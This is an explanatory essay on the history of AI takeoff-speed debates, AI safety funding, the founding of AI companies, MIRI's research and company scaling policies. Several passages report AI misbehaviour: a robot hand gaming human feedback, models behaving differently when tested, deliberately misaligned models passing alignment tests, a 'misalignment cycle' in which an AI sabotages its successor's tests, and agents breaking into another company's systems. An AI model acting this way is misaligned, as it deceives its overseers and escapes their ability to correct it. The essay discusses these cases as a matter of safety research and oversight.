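Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A single missing insight might hold back an otherwise complete system. The AI might have plenty of spare hardware to use, and it could quickly read much of what people have written. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large to people but may be tiny on a scale that includes other kinds of mind, so an AI improving at a steady rate could seem to make a sudden leap.

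Most of these ideas came from the earlier debates. Bostrom added a clear distinction between the effort going into AI and the difficulty of improving it, so people could say which they disagreed about. He also compared the length of a takeoff with the gap between rival projects. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is far enough ahead, in technology and other resources, to achieve complete world domination.

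In past races for important technologies, the runner-up was typically between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the second AI project were six months behind the first and a takeoff lasted a week, the leader would finish long before its rival began. In a ten-year takeoff, the two projects would overlap for nearly the whole time, and neither might ever dominate.

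A serious weakness of the model is that nobody has an independent measure of recalcitrance. Any observed rate of progress fits some value of it, so the ratio can't predict a fast takeoff until someone shows that recalcitrance will be low. Bostrom's reasons for expecting this are plausible, but they are a matter of judgement. Hanson responded to the book in a blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", and remained unconvinced that one system would outgrow the rest of the world.

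The idea of a decisive lead spread beyond the book. In 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he said the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead.

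### Karnofsky and the donors

*Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012, and Musk and Open Philanthropy over the following decade. Thiel seems to have stopped giving in 2015. That year Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Tallinn kept giving, and in 2021 he gave between $15 million and $20 million, much of it for AI safety.

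Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with donors' money. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but it did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

The following year Tallinn tried to persuade GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky that the institute's work was valuable. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn also wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so long before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied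 that this was exactly his issue.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He doubted that the institute's work would reduce the risk, and thought its picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions all being true. He found its record unimpressive for an organization that claimed unusual skill at reasoning. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally thought the complaints were either correct, especially about its past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained.

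One objection concerned the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but doesn't try to achieve anything. It shows a route, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought people could build very powerful AI this way, and that it would be much safer than an AI that acted on its own goals.

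This is a good objection to the assumption that any advanced AI will behave like a paperclip maximizer. But a tool is only as fast as the person who reads its output, so a company that lets its AI act will often get more done than one that doesn't. The pressure to let AI act is greatest if companies believe the winner will keep its lead. Developers have since built many AI agents, but they chose to give those systems the power to act, which supports Karnofsky's claim that doing so is a separate design decision.

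Karnofsky changed his position gradually. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows him still asking MIRI's leaders who was doing what. In 2016 he listed the importance of AI risk as one of three things he had changed his mind about, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a focus area. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky joined.

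GiveWell's blog had called the risks enormous seven years earlier, so the change was largely about whether donors could help and which organizations they should support. OpenAI was bigger and could use more money, but a gift eight times as large also suggests that Open Philanthropy now saw more promise in influencing people who were building AI than in relying on the institute that had first warned about it.

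### DeepMind's first investor

Yudkowsky's clearest link to an AI company is to DeepMind. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis and his two DeepMind co-founders had connections to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. In 2010 Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, planning to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his investment firm put about $2.25 million into DeepMind and became its first major investor. Tallinn has said that he did not invest in that round, but that his fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

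Musk became involved later, after Hassabis told him that a colony on Mars would not protect humanity if superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of this danger and soon invested to be closer to the technology, so fear of AI was a direct reason for at least one investment in building it.

When Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused those conditions. Turning down the larger offer is good evidence that they took the danger seriously, though it doesn't show that the conditions worked.

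### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders left a much fuller record. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also recommended it in a blog essay. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the essay's second part, he thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

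On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk by email that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be better if Google did not get there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

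Musk later gave a more personal explanation, testifying that OpenAI was a response to Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Metz and colleagues date that quarrel to a party in July 2015, two months after Altman's email. It may have strengthened Musk's commitment, but Altman had already proposed the project. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

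OpenAI's founders worried particularly about one person or company controlling AGI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". In 2017 the same two men raised this concern about Musk himself, warning that the proposed company structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. This fear makes most sense if the first project to succeed can keep its lead, as Bostrom thought it might.

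OpenAI says its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would put his share of the early money below a third.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development might become a race, with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised "to stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

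The clause would only work in certain kinds of takeoff. Companies need enough warning to recognize that a rival is close, which a sudden breakthrough would not give them. They also need to agree on what counts as success, which is difficult if AI improves gradually and never crosses a clear threshold. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values.

Anthropic came out of a disagreement within OpenAI. Amodei, who had led a safety team there and had ties to effective altruism, thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021, intending to build AI under very tight controls. Tallinn led its first major funding round, of $124 million. The next round came largely from people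 at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to take billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

### Did the warning help start the companies?

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His post, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is well placed to describe his own decision, but he had a reason to exaggerate because he was responding to a critic who considered his company a threat to everyone's life.

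The case is strongest for DeepMind's funding and the founders' motives. Few investors were interested in AGI in 2010, so an introduction to one who was could have made a real difference. Altman's email shows that fear of Google reaching AGI first was part of the plan for OpenAI from the beginning. Some people in effective altruism have also taken the claim seriously. Alexander Berger, who helped run Open Philanthropy, said that the scientist Michael Nielsen considered the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI, though Berger did not say whether Nielsen was right.

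Commenters on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* countered that market forces would have produced AGI sooner or later, and that people who don't share the fear have made most of the technical advances. Events in 2012 support them, because large companies were already competing for AI talent three years before OpenAI existed. After Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well neural networks could recognize objects, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for the three researchers. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won with $44 million, nearly twenty times Thiel's first investment in DeepMind.

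The warning probably affected who led the field and when, even if somebody would have built similar systems anyway. Google developed the transformer, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed Google to hurry out its own chatbot. If OpenAI would not have existed without the fear of runaway AI, that fear helped bring the commercial race forward. Nobody can say by how much, because that requires knowing what the same researchers and investors would have done otherwise. The race may also be safer than it would have been with founders who didn't worry about extinction.

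A careful person who believes that the first AGI will determine the future, and that someone careless might build it, has a reason to compete to build it first. Yudkowsky reasoned this way in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to arrive before a war fought with nanotechnology. The argument is much weaker if rivals can catch up quickly, because being first then brings less control, while rushing still leaves less time for safety work.

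### Where else AI safety came from

AI safety also had sources outside the rationalist community. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue goals their makers have specified badly, and in 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe cited his clear statement of the problem. Researchers in a separate field, machine ethics, studied how to build moral rules into computers. Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in *AI Magazine* in 1987, and researchers held a symposium on it in 2005. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI itself considered the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 discussion of AI risk intellectually independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

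Academic machine learning contributed problems that researchers could study on existing systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw anything to clean. It might also behave badly in a building unlike the one where it learned. These problems can occur in a machine that cannot improve itself.

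The groups still overlapped. Amodei and Olah co-wrote the paper, and Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI, also funded university research. The surviving documents show that the early debates influenced what some founders feared and where some donors gave money, but not that the technical methods came from those debates. Many of the methods, including learning from rewards, had been studied in computer science long before LessWrong existed.

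## How did the expected speed of takeoff shape safety work?

People who expected a sudden takeoff mostly worked on theory, because they thought nobody would get the chance to correct a mistake, while those who expected gradual change mostly tested existing AI systems and tried to fix what went wrong. (Hibbard's case for regulation had also depended on a forecast of speed.) MIRI went furthest with theory, but by 2024 it had lost hope of finishing in time and was asking governments to stop AI development instead.

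### Theory first

MIRI published its technical programme in December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct it. They assumed that the first version would contain mistakes.

They argued that no amount of testing would be enough, because a superintelligent machine might find plans that its makers had never imagined. Their example was a program that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, by variation and selection. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have discovered this in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

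So Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand the problem formally before anyone built the machine. They compared this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because one move doesn't necessarily follow from another, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too big to search, but programmers can use the ideal to understand what a practical chess program should approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general.

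This first version said it was "crucial that the theory come first" where mistakes could cost lives. A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, said only that "certain theoretical insights" should come first.

The agenda says very little about speed. Good's intelligence explosion appears in a footnote to the revised version, and the main argument is that the stakes are high. The authors thought the work would be useful whether smarter-than-human machines were ten years away or a hundred. But high stakes alone don't rule out trial and error. Airliner crashes can kill hundreds of people, and engineers have still learned a great deal from them. The case for putting theory first also depends on thinking that there might be no chance to learn from the first serious failure. The most obvious reason to think so is a fast takeoff. Another is that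 an AI might hide its intentions until it was too powerful to stop.

One reader raised this objection early, in the comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong post announcing the agenda. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. They thought safety and capability "must co-evolve", and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

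### How can a machine trust its successor?

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one of them on "Vingean reflection". The name refers to Vinge's point that people can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do. A self-improving AI can't fully predict its own successor either, but it must still decide whether building that successor is safe.

Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one at a time, because an AI that could work them all out wouldn't need the successor. So it has to argue in general terms:

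1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can't prove step 2 because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. So if T could prove step 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and its proofs of safety would be worthless. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting lack of trust the Löbian obstacle.

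The theorem follows from Gödel's better-known result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add "P is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged system can deduce that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to saying that T remains consistent when "P is false" is added, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves P.

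The AI can get around this by trusting only weaker successors. If it has an extra axiom that T's proofs can be trusted, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor lacks the axiom and can't approve another like itself. An AI that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that the next weaker system can be trusted, can have only a hundred generations of successors. Each generation might be better at engineering than the last, but it could trust fewer proof systems. MIRI wanted a design that "tiles", meaning it can keep approving successors like itself indefinitely.

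The demand for proof came from the number of times an AI might rewrite itself during a fast takeoff. If each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the AI's goals intact, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is about 37 per cent. For the goals to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, each rewrite could have only about a one in 100 billion chance of altering them, which is far below the error rate anyone achieves by thinking carefully.

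This calculation assumes that errors are permanent. If people can notice and undo a bad rewrite, each rewrite can be much less reliable, so the demand for proof also depends on how much time they will have to do so.

MIRI made some progress by replacing proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others there described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. A reasoner using it can come to trust its own future estimates. But the method is far too slow for any real problem. Trusting one's own later opinions is also easier than trusting a new machine with a different design.

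One could also keep part of the AI fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for work on tiling agents, suggested assuming that the learning algorithm has a level that never changes, while the AI it produces can still become very powerful. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a practical system like this. Its base model stays frozen, and the system changes only a small component that steers the model and the software around it. Each change must pass a statistical test, and the tests share a fixed error budget. Accepting a known risk instead of requiring certainty is sensible, but this approach avoids the hardest case, because the tests can only select among things the frozen model could already do.

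### MIRI gives up on its research

From 2017, MIRI put most of its effort into new projects that it kept largely private. Soares hoped to find a basis for AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

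That judgement covered only the 2017 projects. A small team continued the older agenda, but Soares and Yudkowsky lost confidence in that too, as AI improved faster than the theory did. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave and continue independently. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

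By then the institute had changed its purpose. In January, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and so had the public's reaction. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

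MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed some hope, relatively speaking, for an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI for a very long time. In its communications strategy the following month, MIRI (2024) said that only a worldwide shutdown would be enough. If governments wouldn't agree to one yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

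MIRI abandoned its theoretical programme mainly because it expected AGI too soon, rather than because it expected a fast takeoff. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. If the theory needs thirty years, it will be too late even if takeoff is gradual. Putting theory first always carried this risk, because nobody could make AI companies wait for it.

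Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the decision. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, thought research was still what the organization did best in the longer term, and wanted more experiments and work on safety standards. A commenter on the January announcement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever attempted original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter also pointed out that physicists had looked for the ether for decades before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. That is a fair reason not to call the problem hopeless, but a search that takes decades would be too slow if only nine years remain.

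Another reader asked what the world would do with a pause if MIRI stopped supporting the research that a pause was meant to allow. The reply from MIRI's side was that it still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular. This is consistent, though it leaves MIRI asking for time without a favoured plan for using it. (Soares and Yudkowsky do have one, which is to improve human intelligence first and let the improved humans solve alignment.)

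The successor problem remains, although Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which don't act by proving theorems about themselves. Developers who let one model help train the next still have to decide whether to trust it.

### Test it and see what goes wrong

In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might reach human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, safety researchers could start working with current systems instead of waiting for a new theory, because human-level AI would be similar to those systems. This view fits a gradual takeoff, which Christiano also expected.

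An experiment he published with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 shows how the work proceeds. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned to do what the network predicted the person would prefer. About 900 choices were enough. In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping the object. The researchers noticed and added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

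This was the kind of mistake Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about, but the researchers could correct it easily because the robot was weak and they were watching. How far such lessons apply to later AI depends on how long AI stays at levels where mistakes are survivable, and whether later mistakes resemble earlier ones.

People also need to judge what the AI has done, which gets harder as the AI improves. The usual answer is to have other AI systems help. In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to solve the alignment problem within four years, partly by building an AI that could do alignment research. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. According to MIRI, Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

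The idea outlived the team, and by late 2026 AI systems were doing most of the checking at the leading companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, about one or two in every thousand. People read around 50 of the flagged records, which was at most about one in a million of all records.

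A low rate of human review isn't necessarily dangerous, since nobody reads every transaction at a bank either. The danger depends on whether the automated monitors catch what matters. The evidence on this is worrying, because people can learn from failures only if they can see them, and models are getting better at recognizing tests and behaving differently during them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus".

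Companies also have a commercial reason to shrink the human share. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing the wait entirely would make them up to five times as fast. As AI speeds up everything else, each remaining human check takes up a larger part of the total time, so companies have more reason to remove it.

Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear what they call a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned AI that helps train its successor could pass on its goals, or sabotage the tests that would reveal them, and each successor would be more capable than the last. This is the same problem as Vingean reflection, except that people have to trust the successor and nobody expects a proof. They stress that this could happen without an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would leave less time to catch it.

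### Should AI do the alignment research?

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein expected AI to do much of the work on the way to superintelligence. They saw little danger in leaving computer vision research to machines, because an AI with almost any goal would have reason to improve its vision. But they thought an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers couldn't safely do alignment research, such as designing methods for making AI honest.

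Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, makes a related argument in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He thinks it is sensible to get some help from capable AI with alignment, but he considers fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because creating the AI that does it would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. If they get that system wrong, no later human check will save them. He calls relying on such automation a "Hail Mary", although he thinks it is better than nothing if companies are going to start self-improvement anyway.

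His argument is strong against a clean handover followed by a fast takeoff. It is weaker if the handover takes years and people keep checking the results. For example, researchers can test an AI's proposed method for detecting deception on models they have deliberately made deceptive. That wouldn't settle whether the method works on a cleverer model, but it would provide some evidence. Conitzer worries that people will be unable to stay involved, either because the process is too fast or because the judgements are too complex. Slowing down would give people more time, but the judgements might still be too complex for them.

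### Limiting what an AI can do

A third programme focuses on an AI's access to the world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that even a superintelligence has to test its ideas, and that tests take time. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems are allowed to do and know, and worry less about how intelligent they are.

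In his model, intelligence is the probability β that an agent goes straight to the best available idea. Otherwise it picks an idea at random. If a fraction r of all ideas are productive, its chance of testing a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. An ordinary agent might have β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one β = 0.9. The superintelligent agent then finds productive ideas only about 1.7 times as fast if half of all ideas are productive, and about 4.8 times as fast if a tenth are. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but it can never be more than 9 times as fast, because that is the ratio of the two values of β.

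Luuk's simulations stay within that limit. When each test took a hundred times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, up from 9.4. Requiring permission for some steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

However, the limit follows from how he defines intelligence. A smarter agent in the model chooses better tests but can't invent a quicker one or learn more from the same result. Luuk also recognizes that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, and improving AI software is mostly digital. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could master nanotechnology in a week, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could quickly improve itself.

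### What the companies promised to do

AI companies have addressed the fear of self-improving AI in their own rules, which set levels of ability that require extra precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two such levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the company must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that, for several months, improvements equal to a new model generation take a fifth as long as they did in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

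Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework distinguishes AI that has already sped up AI progress substantially from AI that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost. For both, it calls for stronger protection against theft of the model and a risk review before the company uses the model widely, even internally.

The lower threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was a model able to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher threshold was a speedup large enough to fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

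All these thresholds assume a takeoff slow enough to measure. A company can notice and stop if AI research becomes five times faster and stays that way for months, but if it becomes a thousand times faster over a weekend, the rule takes effect only after the takeoff has happened. The thresholds also depend on the companies to measure themselves and then act against their own commercial interest.

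Anthropic weakened that second commitment in February 2026. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, and drops the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one, which is a real argument for the change. But several companies usually have models of similar ability, so a pledge that applies only to a clear leader may never apply to anyone. By November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had announced that it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

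### The calls to set the pace

If no company will slow down alone, they could all slow down together. In July 2026 a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for control over the pace of automated AI research. In September Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry-wide agreement on pace, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would make the same commitment.

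Others thought this was too mild. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". Altman himself told the United Nations Security Council that AI might move too fast for people to follow or intervene.

Governments agreed to talk but did not set a pace for AI development. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

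People who want conditions on self-improvement don't agree on what those conditions should be. Conitzer joined a working group on this question in October 2026, at a meeting held by the safety organization FAR.AI. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with proposals, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so widely because people were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined an AI that was much better at hacking and mathematics, some an AI that ran its own factories, and some an AI whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

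People at the meeting also disagreed about whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company does better by going ahead whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither did. The answer depends on how dangerous the companies think self-improvement is. Suppose that holding back together is worth 0 to each company, getting there first is worth 10, coming second is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one company goes ahead or both do, and that each has an even chance of winning a race.

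If both companies put the risk below about 2.4 per cent, both would rather race. Between 2.4 and about 9 per cent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement will stop them. Above 9 per cent, neither wants to go ahead unless it expects the other to, so each may stop if it can see that its rival has. A company that is really frightened therefore has a strong reason to let outsiders see what it is doing.

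Outsiders can currently see little of how the companies are automating research. Pistillo and colleagues found that the companies report on it voluntarily and occasionally, each using its own measures. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common standard quickly. The standard would focus on how much reviewing and decision-making the companies have handed to AI, because people still set the direction of research and approve the most important decisions.

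## Why did many researchers come to expect a gradual takeoff?

Many researchers came to expect a gradual takeoff largely because Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds", that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built the strongest kind. The post revisited some of Hanson's arguments without depending on copies of human brains. Several LessWrong readers wrote that it had changed their minds, though at least one found it unconvincing and came to think a fast takeoff was more likely. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

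### A "slow" takeoff is still very fast

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any one-year doubling would pass the test automatically.

World output now grows by a little under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year. Christiano guessed that AI that could produce 50 per cent growth would arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could produce 100 per cent growth. His "slow" takeoff is therefore closer to what Bostrom called moderate. He warned that people could still easily fail to prepare in time.

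The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, and its output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

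Suppose AI output grows at a steady rate, from about 1 per cent of what people produce to three times as much in five years. Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. It then doubles again in the fifth year. This takeoff counts as slow, even though AI output grows so quickly, because a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would first double within a year when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. No four-year doubling would have come first, so that takeoff would be fast.

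By this definition, nearly all past economic growth counts as slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, took estimates of past world output and checked whether each doubling had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. The Industrial Revolution fit the definition, but two earlier periods apparently did not. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming.

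This supports Christiano less than it seems to. Figures for prehistoric output are rough guesses, and farming is one of the few past changes Hanson thought comparable to AI. If farming arrived in a fast takeoff and industry in a slow one, there is one historical example of each.

### Why would weaker AI matter first?

Christiano argues that slightly weaker AI will come before very powerful AI, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect. By the time anyone builds the strongest system, others will already be using systems nearly as good. An AI that could have taken over the world of 2018 might arrive in a world where its rivals also have advanced AI.

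He answered most arguments for a fast takeoff by saying that an intermediate step would come first. An AI that improves itself slowly would come before one that improves itself quickly. If training a much larger model would produce a leap in ability, somebody would train a medium-sized one first.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but he thought this proved very little. He said the gap might be five days instead of five years, and pointed out that Fermi's nuclear pile had no great effect on the world an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction.

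The mathematics of chain reactions partly supports both men. Suppose every improvement leads on average to f further improvements, with f below one. The total gain is 1/(1 − f) times the first improvement, which is 2 times at f = 0.5, 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. If f rises slowly, people will notice AI becoming much more useful long before f reaches one. If f goes from 0.5 to above one in a week, they won't have time to use the systems in between. Christiano's argument shows that intermediate systems will exist, but it doesn't show that they will last for years.

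Paul Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because companies try hard to make AI useful, so they seldom miss large gains. He gave the same answer to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which he considered the best argument for a fast takeoff. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so a few changes could improve that ability enormously. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it sets one up, its sales jump overnight, but only because its managers had missed something obvious.

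Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability. But he thought, as he had in 2008, that a small change in a mind's design could give it abilities in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change. That seems right, but developers who are looking for one might find it early, while their AI is still too weak for the change to be decisive.

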